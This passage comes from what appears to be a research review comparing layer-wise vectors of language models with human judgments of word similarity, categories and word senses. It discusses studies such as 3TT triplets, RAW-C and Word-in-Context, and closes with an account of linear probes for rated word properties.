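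Here $m_\ell(t)$ is layer $\ell$'s choice on triplet $t$, $h(t)$ is the majority's choice, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5.

The average person agrees with the majority 82% of the time. This is a useful benchmark, but a layer could in principle do better and match the majority on every triplet. The 82% is also slightly inflated, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

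| Model | Pretrained, best layer | Instruction-tuned, best layer | Instruction-tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OpenELM-3B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
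| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the best layers score close to the average person. OpenELM-450M, a small model from Apple, reaches 0.82, while the version with 3 billion parameters reaches only 0.77, so the larger model isn't always better. A method based on the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, in which people rated how strongly words evoke each sense and bodily action, scores 0.74. The pretrained Qwen and Minitron models score lower than that.

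With 2,539 triplets, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.8 is about 0.008, so a gap of 0.01 between two models is weak evidence that one is better. The scores are also a bit too high, because Linhardt and colleagues chose the best of the attention, feed-forward and residual stream vectors from every layer using the same triplets they used to calculate the reported scores.

Instruction tuning appears to have a large effect in some model families. Qwen-2.5-7B scores 0.66 before tuning and 0.79 after. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that tuning brought the model's vectors into line with human judgments, but a difference in input format could account for much of the gain. The pretrained version received the bare word, while the tuned version received it inside a chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's message. *One Word Is Not Enough* reports that formatting alone, such as an added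 space, raised one Qwen model's SimLex-999 score by 0.21. Running the pretrained model with the same template would show how much of the gain comes from the template.

### How accuracy changes over the layers

In OpenELM-1.1B, choice accuracy rises almost steadily until the last third of the layers. In Gemma2-2B, it has two peaks, which instruction tuning flattens considerably. The accuracy curve differs between model families even though all 32 models alternate attention and feed-forward steps in the same way.

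Later layers improve a word's vector even when the word has no sentence around it, which is a little surprising. This is probably partly because the study uses only the vector of the word's last token. 3TT contains long words such as *waterwheel* and *butterscotch*. If a model splits *waterwheel* into *water* and *wheel*, the layer 0 vector is the input embedding of *wheel* alone, and only later layers can add information from *water* through attention. The BERT studies mostly averaged a word's tokens, so their layer 0 vectors already included every piece. Using the last token puts the lowest layers of decoders at a disadvantage, but it can hardly explain an improvement that continues into the second half of a model, long after attention could have combined the pieces.

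The curves for the residual stream are smoother than those for the attention and feed-forward vectors. Linhardt and colleagues measured this with the total variation, which adds up the changes in accuracy from each layer to the next:

$$tv = \sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\big|\,\text{accuracy}(\ell) - \text{accuracy}(\ell-1)\,\big|$$

Scores varied least from layer to layer in the residual stream and most in attention. This is expected, because most of the residual stream's content carries over from one layer to the next, while each attention step produces its output afresh. The residual stream also often has a model's highest score. Otherwise, the highest score usually comes from a single attention layer. Such an isolated peak deserves some suspicion, because attention has the most volatile of the three curves and is therefore the most likely to produce a high score by chance.

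### Cat, rat and meow

Given the anchor *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*. The best layer of every pretrained model chose *rat*.

As a made-up example, suppose a layer gives *cat* and *rat* a cosine of 0.50, and *cat* and *meow* a cosine of 0.35. The layer's answer is then *rat*, which counts as an error. But on SimLex-999 the same cosines would almost certainly be in the right order, because cats and rats are both animals, whereas a meow is a sound that cats make.

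People also preferred *lint* to *dishwasher* as a match for *dryer*, and *pier* to *toothbrush* as a match for *surfboard*. The models again disagreed, choosing *dishwasher* and *toothbrush*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association when models match them by type. This reverses the usual worry that language models mistake related words for similar ones.

The three examples don't show how common such disagreements are, because Linhardt and colleagues looked for triplets on which people agreed strongly and every model gave a different answer. Many other triplets don't separate similarity from relatedness. For example, *binoculars* is both more similar and more related to *telescope* than *university* is, so any decent layer will choose it. Still, a layer that represents similarity more purely than its neighbours would lose points on triplets like *cat*,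 *rat* and *meow*, so the best layer on 3TT may not be the best on SimLex-999.

### When people disagree

Choice accuracy ignores how close a choice was. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also tested whether layers separate the two options clearly when people agree, and only narrowly when people are split. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ people chose the two options, human agreement on that triplet is

$$a = \frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{n_1 + n_2}$$

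which is 0.65 for a vote of 14 to 3. For the layer, they took the distance from the anchor to each option, which is 1 minus the cosine, and divided the smaller distance by the larger to get a ratio $c$. In the invented example the distances are 0.50 and 0.65, so $c = 0.77$ and the layer's preference, $1 - c$, is 0.23. A layer that can't separate the options at all has a preference of 0.

The correlation between $a$ and $1 - c$ was always below 0.4, so a layer's preferences account for less than 16% of the variation in human agreement. The correlation was higher for layers with higher choice accuracy, but not for bigger models.

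Some of this is noise in the human data. With 17 votes and a typical majority of 82%, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.19. The ratio also poorly reflects what makes people agree. For example, nearly everyone may pick *pier* over *toothbrush* as the match for *surfboard*, because a pier has some connection with the sea and a toothbrush has none. But if both words are far from *surfboard* in the model, say at distances of 0.90 and 0.95, the layer's preference is only 0.05.

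There is probably also a deeper reason. The question doesn't specify the kind of similarity, so people may split because some judge by type and others by association. A layer has only one distance for each pair of words, so it shows a near tie only if the two distances being compared happen to be almost equal. That has little to do with how many people read the question each way.

### A small model's vectors and its answers

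Linhardt and colleagues also prompted the instruction-tuned models with the question, telling them to reply with exactly one of the two options. The last column of the table above shows how often the replies matched the majority.

Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B did no better than a coin toss, although each has a layer that reaches 0.80. Badly formatted replies made up just 1% and 4% of the total, too few to explain these results, but they do explain OpenELM's, since it almost never replied in the required form. The small models' vectors contain information about which words go together that their answers don't reflect.

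The gap between the models' answers and their best layers closes as the models get larger. In the Qwen family, the answers scored 0.44, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.79 as the models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the best layers stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Swapping the order of the two options changed the results a lot for the smaller Qwen models. When given the short question that the human raters had received, with no instructions about format, most models scored close to 0 because their replies didn't fit the scoring rules.

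A model's answers can score higher than its best layer. Linhardt and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Its best layer reached 0.71, but its answers reached 0.80. This is evidence against a possibility they raise, that a model's best layer sets an approximate upper limit on its answers. A model that writes several hundred words about *cat*, *rat* and *meow* can work out a comparison that is not present in the vectors of the single words. The vectors of isolated words can therefore understate a model's abilities. With small models, the answers can also understate what the vectors contain.

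### Comparisons that use no layer or only one

This gap matters for the largest comparison of models with human choices, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared 77 models with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, who saw pictures of objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts.

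Studdiford and colleagues used the models' answers to questions instead of vectors from any layer. They argue that there is no general way to identify which part of a model holds human-like knowledge of meaning across different model families, so comparing hidden states would be unfair. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?", covering 128 of the objects. An algorithm then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space, with those the model often judged similar close together. Finally, they rotated, scaled and shifted this space to fit a similar one built from the human choices, and calculated the share of the variation in the human space that it explained ($R^2$).

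Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Linhardt and colleagues also studied three of the model pairs in this study, which allows a rough comparison of how tuning changes vectors and answers.

| Model | Best layer on 3TT: pretrained | tuned | Answers on THINGS ($R^2$): pretrained | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.178 | 0.440 |
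| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.104 | 0.459 |

Although neither the two scales nor the words are comparable, tuning barely changed the vectors of Gemma2-2B while more than doubling the agreement of its answers. Much of the benefit that Studdiford and colleagues found may come from learning to answer questions rather than from a more human-like arrangement of concepts. Because they avoided choosing a layer, they could not distinguish between these explanations. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) combines both kinds of data by comparing every layer with models' own forced choices.

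*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* uses hidden states, with one vector per concept. The study gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by examples of descriptions matched with words, and took the vector from which the model would predict *moon*. The odd one out predicted from these vectors matched people's choices in 52.4% of THINGS triplets. Guessing would match 33%, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 68%. Mismatches were most common where people chose mainly by colour, followed by texture and shape. People can see these properties in a picture, but a text model has to infer them.

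On SimLex-999 the vectors reached a correlation of 0.776, practically the same as the 0.78 between one human rater and the average of the others. Recent SimLex-999 results for decoders tend to give one score for a whole model. They show that large decoders contain vectors that match human similarity ratings far better than anything researchers got from BERT, but they don't show where in the model the match is best. The results are also partly due to the input, since a description of the intended concept removes ambiguities that the raters had to resolve for themselves.

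### Categories and their typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) show in *From Tokens to Thoughts* how the choice of layer can affect a conclusion. They digitised three psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people judged how well items such as *robin* and *chair* fit categories such as *bird* and *furniture*. Together the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers placed each word in the sentence "This is a [word]." and tested more than 40 models, using both the input embeddings and the hidden states after every layer.

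At each layer, an algorithm sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. Shani and colleagues then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the human categories. This score is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for a match no better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The best layer was typically in the middle or later part of the model, and scores declined in the final layers.

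The size of the improvement is uncertain. A detailed table in the same study lists the input embeddings' score on each of the three experiments. None exceeds 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 0.45. If the lower figures are right, the improvement from the layers is much larger than the headline comparison suggests.

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether models reflect this, Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine between the model's vectors for each item and its category name. In each model, they tested only the input embedding, which they considered directly comparable to the isolated words in the original experiments, and the layer that had sorted items into categories best.

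Most correlations were below 0.2 at both the input and the layer that best separated categories. In BERT-large, the correlation in one experiment fell from 0.378 at the input to -0.120 at the category layer. Shani and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic trade-off, in which the layers that best separate categories lose the finer structure within them. Their tables support this only weakly. In the largest of the three experiments, with 552 items, the correlation with typicality was weaker at the category layer than at the input in 15 of the 30 transformer models that appear in both tables, stronger in 13 and unchanged in two.

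Testing only these two layers can also miss a better one. The layer that best separates birds from furniture may not be the one that best places robins near the word *bird*, and a layer between the two, or above both, might capture typicality better. The low correlations therefore show that these two sets of vectors capture typicality poorly, but not that the models as a whole do.

The layer that best matches human categories can also change as a model trains, even when the human judgments and extraction method stay the same. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, through 57 stages of its training. The match with human categories rose quickly during the first 100,000 steps and slowly after that. During the slower period, the best layer moved from about layer 29 down to layer 23, with no loss of agreement. The scores fluctuated considerably between stages, but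 the overall direction was stable.

### A final layer that came first

Chen, Chersoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective*, found the best match in the last layer of a model. They studied semantic transparency, which is how far the meaning of a compound follows from its parts. The Chinese word for *snowman*, which combines *snow* and *man*, is transparent, while the word for *things*, which combines *east* and *west*, is opaque.

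Twenty native speakers rated 2,675 compounds from 0 to 5 on three questions: how much the first part contributes to the meaning, how much the second part does, and how predictable the whole is from the two. Chen and colleagues used a Chinese version of BERT-base. They averaged the vectors of each compound and each part over 10 Wikipedia sentences, then compared them by cosine similarity. The final layer, layer 12, had the highest correlation with all three ratings: 0.486 for predictability, 0.440 for the second part and 0.412 for the first. The lower layers, except layer 1, also correlated fairly well with the ratings.

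The nature of the task probably explains much of this. Chinese BERT treats each character as a token, so a compound and its parts share tokens. Suppose the two parts have input embeddings $u$ and $v$ of equal length. If we leave out position vectors, the compound's vector at layer 0 is simply their average, and its cosine with the first part is

$$\cos\!\left(u, \frac{u+v}{2}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos(u,v)}{2}}$$

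The cosine with the second part is exactly the same, so the input embeddings can't show that one part contributes more than the other. They can also make an opaque compound look more transparent than a transparent one. If *east* and *west* have a cosine of 0.8, each has a cosine of 0.95 with the word for *things*. If *snow* and *man* have a cosine of 0.2, each has a cosine of only 0.77 with *snowman*. The model needs its layers to represent *things* as something other than a mixture of *east* and *west*, because only they can combine the characters and use the sentence around them. Tests such as SimLex-999 mostly compare words with no tokens in common, so input embeddings don't have this problem there.

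Chen and colleagues cite two studies of English compounds that differ on the best layer. In one, by Miletic and Schulte im Walde, BERT's lower layers held more information about how 280 noun compounds get their meaning. In the other, by Buijtelaar and Pezzelle, the middle to higher layers best predicted transparency ratings.

Chen and colleagues caution that their choice of sentences and their averaging over characters may have influenced the result. But the small number of sentences is unlikely to have favoured the final layer, because averaging over only 10 sentences leaves more noise in BERT's upper layers than in its lower ones. Layer 12 still came first, and its lead would probably grow with more sentences.

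## Judgments of the same word in different sentences

The comparisons so far were between different words, such as *cup* and *mug*. Other tests use the same word in two sentences. For example, people read "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a baseball bat" and judge whether *bat* means the same thing in both, or how closely the two meanings are related.

The input embedding can't distinguish between meanings of the same word, although it reached 98% of BERT's best English score on Multi-SimLex. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows the word *bank* through GPT-2 in a text that mentions both a financial bank and a river bank. Without position vectors, every occurrence of *bank* has the same input embedding, so any two have a cosine similarity of 1 whatever they mean. Differences between them arise only in the transformer layers.

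A layer that suits word types may fail here. On SimLex-999, it helps if a word's vector hardly changes from sentence to sentence, but here people are judging how the word's meaning changes between sentences. Larger vector changes aren't always better, though. Ethayarajh found some of the largest in words like *the*, which hardly have multiple senses. A good layer has to give *bat* very different vectors in "a fruit bat" and "a baseball bat", but nearly the same vector in "a fruit bat" and "a furry bat".

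### Llama 2 and BERT on Word-in-Context

Most early work on this question studied encoders. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2, a decoder with 32 layers, with BERT-large on a dataset called Word-in-Context (WiC). Each item has two sentences that share a word, and a label for whether the word has the same meaning in both. People get 80% of the answers right, and guessing would get 50%.

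For each layer, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the two sentences through the model separately, and average the hidden states of the word's tokens in each.
2. Standardise the vectors. Each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector, $h_k$, becomes $z_k = (h_k - m_k)/s_k$, where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the sample.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two standardised vectors.
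4. Answer "same meaning" if the cosine is above a threshold.

Liu and colleagues used 638 items to set a separate threshold for each layer, then measured accuracy on 1,400 others. They did not train a classifier, so the scores depend on how each layer arranges the vectors.

| Model and input | Vector taken from | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Nouns | Verbs | Best layer without standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
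| Llama 2, sentence once | the word | 11 of 32 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 6 (60.9) |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | the word in the second copy | 8 of 32 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 9 (64.5) |
| Llama 2, question about the word | the final colon | 21 of 32 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 28 (71.1) |
| BERT-large, sentence once | the word | 22 of 24 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 23 (67.8) |

The standard error of these accuracies is about 1.2 points, so the last two rows are practically tied.

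A decoder can't use later words when it computes a word's vector. In "the bank of the river", the only context available for *bank* is *the*. For the second row, Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model the sentence twice and took the vector of the second *bank*, which can attend to the whole first copy, including *of the river*. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points overall and by 6.9 points for verbs.

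Verbs had more to gain from repeating the sentence because 19.2% of the target verbs begin their sentence, compared with 14.3% of the nouns, and a word in that position has no earlier context. But lack of context doesn't fully explain why Llama 2 did worse on verbs than on nouns. Even with the sentence repeated, verbs were 7.1 points behind, whereas in BERT-large they were slightly ahead.

Repeating the sentence moved Llama 2's best layer down from 11 to 8 with standardising, but up from 6 to 9 without it. The study can therefore only place the peak between layers 6 and 11, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.35. BERT-large's peak is clearly near the top, at a relative depth of over 0.9. In BERT-base, by contrast, the upper layers did worst on pairs of different words when researchers averaged each word's uses into one vector.

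Standardising improved the best score in all four conditions, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Liu and colleagues present it as a remedy for anisotropy, but uniformly high cosines would not lower scores in this test, because each layer has its own threshold, which can be set higher to compensate. The gain must therefore come from a change in how the pairs rank by cosine. Most likely, a few of the 4,096 numbers are much larger than the rest and dominate the cosine until dividing by $s_k$ puts all the numbers on the same scale.

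### The token before the word

Llama 2's accuracy at the target word falls after its early peak, though it stays above 50% even in the top layer. To find out what the upper layers do instead, Liu and colleagues again repeated the sentence, but took the vector of the token just before the target in the second copy. In the *bank* example, this token is the word *the* at the start of the second copy, the position from which the model predicts *bank*. Accuracy at this position kept rising with depth.

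The method in the third row of the table gave a similar curve. The input was a prompt of the form *In this sentence "the bank of the river", "bank" means in one word:*, and the vector came from the final colon, where the model would begin its answer. Liu and colleagues describe this curve as rising throughout, although it peaked at layer 21 rather than 32. They conclude that Llama 2's lower layers represent the meaning of the current word, while its upper layers are devoted to predicting the next one.

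The result for the preceding token implies that the upper layers hold more than a prediction of the next word. The next word is *bank* in both sentences, so a vector that contained only the predicted word would be the same in both and couldn't distinguish the two meanings. The additional information may be the topic of the sentence or the words that followed *bank* in the first copy. Testing an unrelated token in the second copy would show whether the position just before the target is special or whether the upper layers represent the topic everywhere.

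The evidence also comes from a single decoder, tested only in English. WiC's yes-or-no labels limit what this evidence can show about agreement with people, because two uses of a word can be more or less alike.

### Degrees of relatedness

Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, point out that *runs* in "the cheetah runs" is closer in meaning to *runs* in "the jaguar runs" than to *runs* in "the toddler runs", although a dictionary would list all three under one sense. Capturing such differences does not raise a layer's WiC score if the cosines for all three pairs are above the threshold.

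Seventy-seven students rated how related two uses of the same word were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The ratings covered 112 ambiguous English words, each shown in four short sentences, two for each meaning. The four sentences usually differed by a single word and formed six pairs per word, or 672 in all. The median rating was 4 when both sentences used the same sense. When the senses differed, the median was 0 for homonyms, words like *bat* whose meanings are unrelated, and 2 for polysemes, words like *lamb* whose meanings are connected.

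Other researchers have collected graded ratings in different ways:

- Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, followed the RAW-C design with 102 Spanish nouns and 812 sentence pairs. *Aceite*, for example, can be olive oil or motor oil.
- Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, chose 28 nouns with closely connected senses. A newspaper can fire its editor, get wet in the rain or be uninteresting, and is a company, an object and a text in turn.
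- Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Word class flexibility*, took 138 common words that can be nouns or verbs. Five people per word wrote a sentence for each use and rated the similarity of the two meanings from 0 to 2. *Work* scored 2 and *ring* scored 0.
- DeLong, Trott and Kutas (2022), in *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words*, put both meanings into one slightly comical sentence, such as "The player swung a bat and the vampire was bit by one." People rated how similar *bat* and *one* were in meaning, from 1 to 7.

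All five studies compared the ratings with cosines from an encoder. The next table gives the absolute value of each correlation, since the sign is negative when researchers use distance instead of similarity.

| Ratings | Model | Layers compared | Best layer | Correlation with people | One rater with the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and Bergen | BERT | none | – | 0.58 | 0.79 |
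| Rivière and colleagues | BETO (Spanish, 12 layers) | all | 12, almost flat from 7 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Haber and Poesio | BERT-large (24 layers) | the last, and the sum of the last four | sum of the last four | 0.69 | – |
| Li and colleagues | BERT-base (12 layers) | all | flat from about 4 | – | – |
| DeLong and colleagues | BERT-base (12 layers) | all | 12, almost flat from 4 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Similarities between BERT's vectors match people's ratings much less closely than people's ratings match each other. In RAW-C, the cosines from BERT and ELMo together explained 37% of the variation in the ratings. Whether the two uses had the same dictionary sense, and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme, together explained 66%. The vectors put two uses of one sense too far apart and the unrelated meanings of a homonym too close together.

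Haber and Poesio's averages show the same compression. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings averaged 0.89 for the same sense of a polyseme, 0.73 for different senses, and 0.17 for the unrelated meanings of a homonym. The corresponding cosines from BERT-large were 0.88, 0.84 and 0.64. BERT-large puts the three groups in the right order, which raises its correlation with the human ratings, but a handful of homonyms at the bottom of the scale can account for a good part of that correlation. In an earlier version of the dataset, BERT-base's correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, and Haber and Poesio list the added homonyms among the reasons for the improvement. When they tested whether words with the same range of senses, such as *newspaper* and *magazine*, followed the same pattern, the correlation was 0.53 in the human ratings and 0.27 in BERT-large.

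### A plateau instead of a peak

Layer 12 came first in two of the three studies that compared every layer, but these judgments don't specifically match the top of BERT, because lower layers did about as well. In BETO, cosines from layer 7 explained 35% of the variation in the ratings, and those from layer 12 explained 36%. DeLong and colleagues found little change after layer 4. Li and colleagues say the upper layers of BERT hold the most information about meaning, but their curve stops rising at about layer 4.

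Rivière and colleagues also calculated a statistic that takes the size of each improvement into account. They predicted the ratings from the cosines of layer 1, then from layers 1 and 2 together, and so on, and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ that came with each new layer. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

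For BETO it was 3.4. Its early layers therefore provide most of what the model can contribute to predicting the ratings, although the last layer predicts them best on its own.

The best layer also depended on what the cosines were used to predict. When Rivière and colleagues used BETO's cosines to predict whether a word had the same dictionary sense in two sentences, layer 6 did best. The sentences and vectors were the same as before, so a yes-or-no test like WiC and a graded test like RAW-C could well favour different layers of the same model.

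Eleven other encoders, nine Spanish and two multilingual, showed one of two patterns across their layers. In models built like BERT and RoBERTa, agreement with human judgments rose and then levelled off. In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, agreement rose and then fell substantially in the last layers. English versions of the models showed the same two patterns on RAW-C, but the difference between the patterns was considerably smaller.

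The plateau is most informative in the noun and verb study, because Li and colleagues averaged vectors much as earlier researchers had done for word types. They averaged the vectors for all of a word's noun uses, did the same for its verb uses, and compared the two means. With the same kind of averaging, BERT-base's scores on SimLex-999 had dropped sharply in the upper half of the model. Averaging alone therefore can't explain that drop, which seems to come from comparing different words. With only 138 words, however, the standard error is about 0.09, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

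Haber and Poesio's result suggests that the very last layer may be slightly past its best. Summing the last four layers of BERT improved the correlation with people by about 6 points over the last layer alone. If $u_\ell$ again stands for what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, and we leave out layer normalisation, the sum for BERT-large is

$$h_{21} + h_{22} + h_{23} + h_{24} = 4h_{21} + 3u_{22} + 2u_{23} + u_{24}$$

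In the sum, the contribution of layer 24 gets a quarter of the weight of everything up to layer 21. A single layer a little below the top might do as well as the sum, but a comparison of two options near the output can't show whether it would, or how well the middle layers would do.

The low correlation of 0.23 in the study by DeLong and colleagues probably has more to do with the task than with the layers. They compared the vector for *bat* with the vector for the pronoun *one*, which starts out as the vector of a different word and can only resemble *bat* if attention has linked the two. A low cosine may therefore reflect a failure to resolve the pronoun. The probability BERT assigned to the pronoun in its place, which doesn't depend on any layer's cosines, did better, with a correlation of 0.35. People rated the similarity lower when this probability was lower.

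### Graded ratings in decoders

Haber and Poesio had to drop GPT-2 from their study because all their sentences begin with the target word, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", so a decoder gives *newspaper* the same vector every time. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided the problem by using only the nouns in RAW-C, where the word that settles the meaning comes first, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", which left 504 sentence pairs. They tested every layer of nine Pythia models, a family of decoders that differ in size but learned from the same text.

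Larger models matched human ratings more closely. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in the ratings. A model with 410 million parameters explained 52%, and the best, with 6.9 billion, explained 60%, close to the human benchmark of 64%. Decoders can therefore match this kind of judgment as well as encoders can, provided that they have already processed the relevant word.

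The best layer was 3 of 6 in the smallest model and 24 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. The second result seems to contradict the early peak in Llama 2, but the difference may come from the test sentences. Two WiC sentences can differ in every word but the target, so the model's predictions of the next word will differ too, often for grammatical reasons. In RAW-C the sentences are nearly identical, and the predictions after "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" differ mainly because the meaning does. A top layer that mainly encodes predictions would then still separate the senses. Running both datasets through the same decoder would test this.

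Rivière and Trott also looked for the parts of the model responsible for these scores. Each attention step consists of several parallel units, called heads, that can draw on different tokens. In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3, the layer that best matched human judgments, directed much of their attention from *lamb* to the crucial word, *marinated*. Disabling that attention lowered layer 3's score by about a fifth beyond the drop from disabling two other heads in the same layer.

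Disabling six such heads in layers 1 to 6 of the 410-million-parameter model did slight damage in the first half of the model, but by the last layers it had no more effect than disabling other heads. Later heads evidently supply the same information in other ways, so the high score of layer 24 doesn't depend on any one early step.

### Good answers, poor cosines

Much larger decoders can do very badly on the same kind of comparison. *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 236 of Haber and Poesio's sentence pairs. Each model repeated the two sentences, explained how the word's meanings compared, and then rated their similarity from 1 to 100. The researchers took the word's vectors from the repeated sentences, so the model had already processed the full context.

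| Model | Written ratings | Cosines, last layer | Cosines, average of last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.446 | 0.001 | -0.002 |
| Mistral | 0.404 | -0.020 | -0.020 |

All figures are correlations with human ratings. The written ratings agreed moderately with the human ones, while the cosines barely agreed with them. With 236 pairs, the standard error is about 0.07, so even Llama 3's 0.110 could be chance. BERT-large, also using its last four layers, had reached 0.69 on the full set of pairs.

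The choice of layers is a plausible cause of the failure, since Llama 2 had done best on WiC in layers 6 to 11. The extraction method may also have contributed. A model that is copying out a sentence can be almost certain of the next word, so its top-layer vector for *newspaper* may mostly represent *fired* in one sentence and *got* in the other. Those next words differ whether or not *newspaper* means the same thing in both sentences. And because both sentences were in one prompt, the first could influence the vector of the word in the second. Anisotropy doesn't explain the failure, because Mistral did no better than Gemma even though random tokens had an average cosine of only 0.14 in its last layer, compared with 0.75 in Gemma's.

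Rivière and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate their Spanish pairs. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 of a typical human rater, while vectors from other models fell below the human level. OpenAI does not release the model's hidden states, so outside researchers cannot test which of its layers, if any, would do as well.

Newer work helps to explain how a model can distinguish two meanings that its top-layer cosines do not. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through GPT-2, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion. In all three, the vectors for two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones. Meanwhile, the models' predictions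 of the next token grew further apart and differed most in the final layers. The measure for predictions was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ after the two uses of the word. It is 0 when the predictions are identical.

Cosines can rise while a difference in meaning persists, because they also reflect everything the two vectors have in common. Suppose the vectors for two uses of *bat* are $c + d$ and $c - d$, where $c$ is the shared part and $d$, at right angles to it, is the part that depends on the meaning. Then

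$$\cos(c+d,\ c-d) = \frac{\|c\|^2 - \|d\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|d\|^2}$$

Suppose a word's vectors in two sentences are $c + d$ and $c - d$, where $c$ is the part they share and $d$ is perpendicular to it. If $c$ has length 2 and $d$ has length 1, the cosine between the vectors is 0.6. If later layers triple $c$ and double $d$, the vectors are twice as far apart, but their cosine rises to 0.8. $d$ can still have a large effect on the token scores, which a matrix computes from the last hidden state.

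To test whether the remaining difference matters, Scott and colleagues used activation patching, in which a hidden state from one run of the model replaces the corresponding state in another, and observed how the output changed. They found that the differences in the late layers directly determine the predictions. The top layers of these decoders therefore still distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, and a low score for their cosines is poor evidence that the distinction is lost.

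However, the layer that separates meanings most widely does not necessarily agree best with human judgments. If a layer put a pet chicken as far from a roast chicken as a fruit bat from a baseball bat, it would separate all the senses but rank the pairs badly, because people consider the two senses of "chicken" closer in meaning.

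## Predicting rated properties of words from each layer

The tests so far compare two words' vectors by their cosine, which is a single number. If a layer puts *funeral* close to *wedding*, the cosine doesn't show whether the vectors also encode that one is sad and the other happy. Other studies test one property at a time. People rate single words for how concrete or pleasant they are, and researchers fit a regression to predict those ratings from a layer's vectors. This shows which aspects of a word's meaning can be predicted from each layer.

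Ratings of this kind cover far more words than similarity ratings do. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, describe the standard set for concreteness, which has scores from 1 to 5 for 40,000 English words, collected from over 4,000 people. *Apple* is highly concrete and *justice* is not. The Lancaster norms for senses and bodily actions cover 39,707 words, with ratings from 3,500 people, according to *Words that make SENSE* (2026). Valence is how negative or positive a word is. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, took valence scores from the Glasgow norms, where an average of about 33 people rated each word from 1 to 9.

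### What a trained probe changes

A linear probe multiplies each number in a word's vector, $h_k$, by a weight $\beta_k$ and adds up the results to predict the rating:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_k \beta_k h_k$$

Ridge regression, a common way to fit such a probe, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_k \beta_k^2$$

where $y_i$ is the human rating of word $i$ and $\alpha$ sets a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 5,120 weights could reproduce the ratings of 3,200 training words exactly and still be useless for any other word. Researchers therefore score the probe on words they left out of training:

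$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average rating $\bar{y}$. A probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

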